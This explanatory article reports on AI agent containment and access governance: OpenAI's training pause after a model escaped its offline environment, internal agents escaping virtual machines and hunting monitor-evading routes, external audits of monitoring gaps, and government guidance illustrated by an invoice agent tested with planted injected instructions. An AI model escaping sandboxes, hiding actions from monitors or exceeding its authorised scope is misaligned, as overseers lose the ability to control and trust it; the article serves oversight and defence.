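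Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This is a considerable expense for a laboratory, but the rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure.

OpenAI had also cut off live internet access during training and built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that models can browse. OpenAI explains in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that a model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and got outside the offline world. The model contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

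OpenAI paused its training of frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. They also found weaknesses that allowed some internet access in almost all of the few services OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging and checking identities.

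OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. There may still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the decision to restart relied on the monitors working.

Training continues without live internet access, and attacks by OpenAI's own agents are now part of the evidence for deciding whether it can proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use to show that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI describes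 that standard as an aspiration.

OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't say what those improvements would be. Without a stated test, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has met its standard or lowered it.

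OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that gives every research job its own identifier. The software that runs a model must get permission from this service before producing a response, and any job that uses an agent needs an approved safety justification. Once a person or a monitor decides to stop a job, the model halts within 35 seconds, though this does not include the time taken to notice the problem. If the service fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

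### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites Astra as an example of the company holding back a model when more time is needed to meet its safety standards.

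OpenAI describes three stages of access: research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and release outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during research. As access grows, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

A very capable model might be acceptable in research but not on customers' computers, partly because some customers will leave a powerful token in a file, as Crane did, and a model that often exceeds its scope is more likely to use it.

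Delaying a major product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is some evidence that its reviews can stop a release. But the company runs the tests, sets the standard and loses money while the model is on hold, so outside checks are especially valuable when it decides to release a model.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of the evidence for restoring access comes from the companies themselves, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In three weeks of testing, it found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to 4o4 AI's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

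METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

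The researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent activity inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even a good monitoring system would have missed problems in the remaining 6% to 25%. The findings cover monitoring up to 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. They still weaken any assurance from that period based on nobody having seen a problem.

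OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for longer assessments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

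In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but these assessors get the material OpenAI considers necessary for each evaluation.

One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Their work includes examining whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits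 its conclusions.

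## Questions that government guidance asks before access is given

AI laboratories can write their own rules for widening an agent's access and hire people to attack their safeguards. Few other organisations can do this, and in 2026 several governments published advice for those that can't. Following the advice is voluntary, but organisations must still comply with data-protection law, which covers agents like any other software that handles personal data.

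### What governments have published

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American partners. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to increase access and autonomy in phases. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

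The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to weigh the risks of each use, limit the agent's tools, require human approval at important points and roll agents out gradually. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The government announced the first version on 22 January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

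The American standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions. It was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April and drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments in mid-November. (The page now says "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft said "AI".) NIST plans a practical guide with examples built in its own laboratory. Until then, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the project's leaders, gives some early advice on logins and approvals.

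The clearest disagreement is over sensitive work. One of IMDA's case studies describes a private bank whose agents read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. The agents can't start work by themselves or make decisions, and people check the results. Under the six agencies' advice, the sensitivity of the documents alone would probably rule this out. IMDA lets the organisation decide whether it can accept the risk that remains after controls are in place.

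Two data-protection regulators have also addressed agents. In February, Spain's AEPD published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). In July, France's CNIL and the country's advisory council on AI, CIANum, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), which Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026) describes as exploratory.

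Put in the order an organisation has to answer them, the questions are as follows. Words in italics are additions to the official questions.

| Question | Who asks it |
|---|---|
| What does the task need? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA, Booth and colleagues |
| Whose data is involved, and who may permit its use? | AEPD, CNIL and CIANum |
| What is the worst outcome, and can anyone undo it? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA |
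| Whose identity does the agent use? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA, Booth and colleagues |
| What will the system record, and who will read it? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA; Booth and colleagues on recording only |
| How does the agent stop, *and which named person can stop it*? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA |
| When should access widen, *and what result, fixed beforehand, would justify it*? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA |
| When does access end, *and who has to renew it*? | ASD's ACSC, IMDA, Booth and colleagues |

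The order matters because each answer narrows the next. People need to know what the agent can reach before they can judge the worst outcome, and which outcome a test must rule out before they can choose a test for wider access.

### What the task needs

The six agencies give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that has web search even though it already has the latest documentation. If a task has a written procedure, IMDA suggests making the agent follow it, which also makes it easier to list what the agent needs.

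IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over limits written in a prompt. In its case study on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's mail, IMDA warns that people can bypass approval rules written in a prompt and that the agent may "forget" them.

Booth and colleagues ask how least privilege can apply to unpredictable work, but don't offer an answer. An organisation can start by letting the agent access only the records listed in the procedure, and have a person review each refused request. This works for repetitive jobs like paying invoices, but much less well for open-ended research.

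### Whose data it is, and people who never agreed

An employee who connects an agent to a shared folder usually has permission to open the files, but that doesn't settle whether the agent may process them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) must justify each use. It has duties to everyone whose data is in the files, including people who don't know about the agent.

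A company doesn't always need these people's consent to use their data. Consent is one of six legal grounds in the GDPR, and a company can often rely on another, such as a contract or a legal obligation to keep accounts. But a supplier's failure to object doesn't count as consent. The company has to identify a legal ground, tell people how it uses their data, and use no more of it than the purpose requires. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, people have a right to object. Using health data requires a further justification.

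Adding an agent can change the risk of giving access, even when the files stay the same. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the Spanish regulator requires organisations to reopen their risk analysis when they add an agent. The analysis must cover what the agent consults, remembers, shares, infers and does. An agent with more autonomy needs more supervision, stricter limits on data and more ways to reverse its actions. The controller must also document where data goes and what role each outside company plays, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*. These companies are likely to include the agent's supplier.

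According to DPA (2026), a policy newsletter, the French note similarly warns that an agent's lasting memory and access to outside sources may make it harder to follow the rules on using data only for a stated purpose, collecting no more than necessary and deleting it in time. Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists badly configured access as a cause of excessive processing and of disclosures beyond the intended purpose.

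When a shared folder contains records of people who never agreed, the company should first ask whether the agent needs those records. If it doesn't, moving them where the agent can't reach them is simpler than finding a legal ground. If it does, whoever is responsible for data protection in the company has to decide, and an employee can't make that decision by clicking "connect". Even permission to open each file may not be enough. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that combines several sources, like the one that revealed the consultant's salary.

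### The worst outcome, and whether anyone can undo it

IMDA separates the factors that make harm worse (sensitive data, the power to change records and irreversible actions) from those that make it more likely (autonomy, a complicated task and exposure to outside material). Even a change to a record may be hard to reverse if it has triggered an obligation, such as a sale.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted requests into three tiers:

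- **Fully automatic (60% of requests).** The agent handles password resets and access requests, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
- **Approval required (30%).** The agent diagnoses a fault and proposes a repair, and an engineer signs off before anything changes.
- **Closed to the agent (10%).** People handle production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions.

Dayos classes everything in its first tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets and access requests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an administrator can lock the account again but can't recover what the impostor has already copied. The agent does confirm its proposal with the person who made the request, but here that person is the impostor. Any judgment of whether a change is reversible therefore has to account for what other people can do before it is reversed.

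### Identity, records and the power to stop

Government agencies agree more on agent identity than the companies selling office assistants do. The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and want systems to refuse any agent missing from a central register. IMDA would tie each identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting for itself or for someone else. NIST warns against giving an agent a person's password, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent took an action.

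IMDA adds a rule of thumb that a person shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than she has. This limits the person who sets up the agent, but someone else may give it orders later. In the six agencies' example, an agent that installs software updates has broad permission to change files. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. To prevent this, the software has to check the rights of the person asking as well as the agent's.

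That example is also a reason to keep logs where the agent can't edit them, as the six agencies recommend. But even a complete log may not reveal an attack. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because every action is logged under the trusted agent's name. To detect the fraud, someone would have to compare the payments with what the company had ordered, so the person who reads the log needs to know the business as well as the software.

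The six agencies recommend monitoring an agent live with a way to interrupt its task, restricting it automatically after unexpected behaviour, and having it stop and ask by default when it is uncertain. IMDA recommends procedures for taking a faulty agent offline. A company should also name a person and a deputy to stop the agent, and check that both can do so from wherever they are likely to be, since Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone. IMDA advises testing the restrictions before deployment by trying forbidden actions, and the same test could include the stop procedure.

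### When access widens and when it ends

The six agencies recommend evaluating an agent continuously to decide when to widen its access and when to roll it back, and using trust scores that fall when the agent behaves abnormally. They don't say which evaluation results should widen access, so a company could follow their advice and still give an agent more access because a month had passed without incident.

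In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency and won't enable the higher levels until its gateway can enforce rules while agents run. This condition depends on the company's own controls, not on how well an agent behaves.

The advice is more definite about ending access. The six agencies want credentials to expire when the job is done and permissions to be checked again at every request. IMDA wants permission to last only for a set time or session and not to pass to another agent. NIST observes that companies often give short-lived agents long-lived keys.

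Expiring credentials don't end standing access if the software renews them automatically. An agent that runs every night may get a new one-hour token each time, long after anyone wanted the job done. The permission to run the job needs its own end date, after which a person has to renew it.

### An invoice agent in four steps

Suppose a Spanish wholesaler with 15 staff receives 400 supplier invoices a month. A bookkeeper checks and pays them, the owner oversees her, and an outside accountant prepares the yearly accounts. They want an agent to take over some of this work. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any agency.

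The agent needs invoices, orders, delivery notes and the list of suppliers, but not email or payroll. Some suppliers are sole traders, so their invoices contain personal data, and delivery notes include drivers' names. The shared folder also holds staff expense claims, including one employee's physiotherapy receipt, which the bookkeeper moves out before the agent sees anything. The worst outcome is a payment to a criminal's account, which the firm may never get back.

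The agent has its own login, which the bookkeeper and the owner can each disable. The accounting system keeps a log that the agent can't change, and the bookkeeper reads it every week. Permission for each step expires after six months unless the owner renews it.

| Step | Evidence required first | Who decides | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on copies of old invoices in a sandbox | Attempts to reach the internet and live files from inside the sandbox fail | Bookkeeper | The agent reaches anything outside the sandbox |
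| Read live records | The agent gets supplier and amount right on 300 old invoices and flags every planted fake, and tests show the login can't change anything | Owner, after reviewing the data-protection risks | The agent opens a record it doesn't need or obeys text in an invoice |
| Draft payments | For two months, its proposals match the correct payments, and tests show the login can't release money or edit bank details | Owner | A draft names an unknown bank account, or the bookkeeper misses a planted error |
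| Release payments of up to €200 | 299 small drafts in a row need no correction, and the bank enforces the limits | Owner, with the accountant's agreement | Money goes to the wrong payee, or the agent's model or instructions change |

A reversal returns the agent to the previous step, or switches it off if it was on the first step. The owner then decides whether the cause has been fixed, and the agent has to produce the evidence again.

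The old invoices have known answers, which makes them a good test of whether the agent can read an invoice. They may contain no attacks, so the bookkeeper adds fakes: a duplicate, one with a changed account number, and one with hidden instructions for the agent to approve it. During the two months of live reading, she decides what to pay before she sees the agent's proposal, because otherwise agreement between them might only mean that she had copied it.

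The last step needs more than a €200 limit per payment, because an agent could make many payments of €199. The bank also caps the daily total at €1,500 and allows payments only to existing suppliers at the account already on file. A person has to confirm any new account by phoning a number the firm already has. If the bookkeeper checks the statement once a week and the agent pays on five days, it could misspend up to €7,500 before she notices.

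Honest mistakes would cost less. If 250 of the 400 monthly invoices are for €200 or less, a 1% failure rate (the upper bound after 299 clean drafts) would mean two or three wrong payments a month, costing about €500. A regular supplier will usually return an overpayment.

The official advice conflicts on this step. The six agencies would probably object to it, since they limit agents to low-risk tasks and want human approval before any high-impact action. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may require approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount.

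The owner has a practical reason to let the agent prepare drafts but not release them. Releasing 250 small drafts by hand takes about 42 minutes a month at ten seconds each, or just over four hours at a minute each. The agent has already done most of the tedious work, so letting it release the drafts too would save a few hours a month at most and expose the firm to a loss of up to €7,500. A company with 50,000 small invoices a month could reasonably decide otherwise.

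### Thresholds and small organisations

The six agencies advise using evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access, but they set no numerical threshold for doing so. They also write that gaps in current tests make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. These limits are in some tension with that advice and more consistent with the agencies' conclusion that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

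A single maximum error rate for every organisation would be a poor rule, because a 1% error rate is tolerable for €20 invoices but not for hospital prescriptions. The agencies could still have told each organisation to write down its own maximum before the trial starts, which would make it harder to lower the standard once people want the agent to pass.

The six agencies wrote their guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and a small firm would struggle to follow it in full. It lists more than 100 recommended practices, including several independent monitoring systems and cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. IMDA's guidance is for any organisation that deploys agents, but it divides responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, and the wholesaler has only an owner and a bookkeeper to fill all four roles.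 Booth and colleagues plan to start with larger organisations' internal agents and may turn to individuals' agents later.

The wholesaler can still take the measures that would protect it most: copying the old invoices, creating a read-only login, setting limits at the bank and putting an end date in the calendar. None of these requires a security team, but the firm's products have to support them. If the accounting program has only one kind of login, the firm can't let an agent read the accounts without also letting it pay. NIST argues that the secure way to connect consumers' agents must also be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords. The same is true of small firms, which mostly accept a product's default settings.

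With so few people, the person who checks the agent may also benefit most from trusting it. The bookkeeper would save the most time if the agent could pay suppliers, so the owner makes that decision and the accountant has to agree.

### Approval when reviewers stop reading

The six agencies rely heavily on human approval for high-impact actions, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They don't discuss approval fatigue, but NIST does, comparing it to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until she accepts one to make the requests stop. NIST warns that careless approvals also undermine accountability, since the record shows that a person agreed to something she may not have read.

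If 1% of the wholesaler's 400 monthly drafts are wrong, a bookkeeper who catches 80% of errors will miss, on average, fewer than one of the four wrong drafts each month. If she caught only about 14%, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands, she would miss three or four.

IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, and a written reason before the riskiest approvals. It also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are probably more useful, because a reviewer who approves a three-page invoice in two seconds hasn't read it, however good the agent is. A slow response is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have been doing something else, so the third step uses planted errors instead.

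Asking her less often would help too. Suppose 30 of the 400 drafts involve a new supplier, a changed bank account or an unusual amount. If checking each one against the order and the delivery note takes five minutes, she could check all 30 in two and a half hours a month. The accounting program could match the other 370 to their orders before she releases them as a batch, and the bank would still refuse to pay any account that isn't on file.
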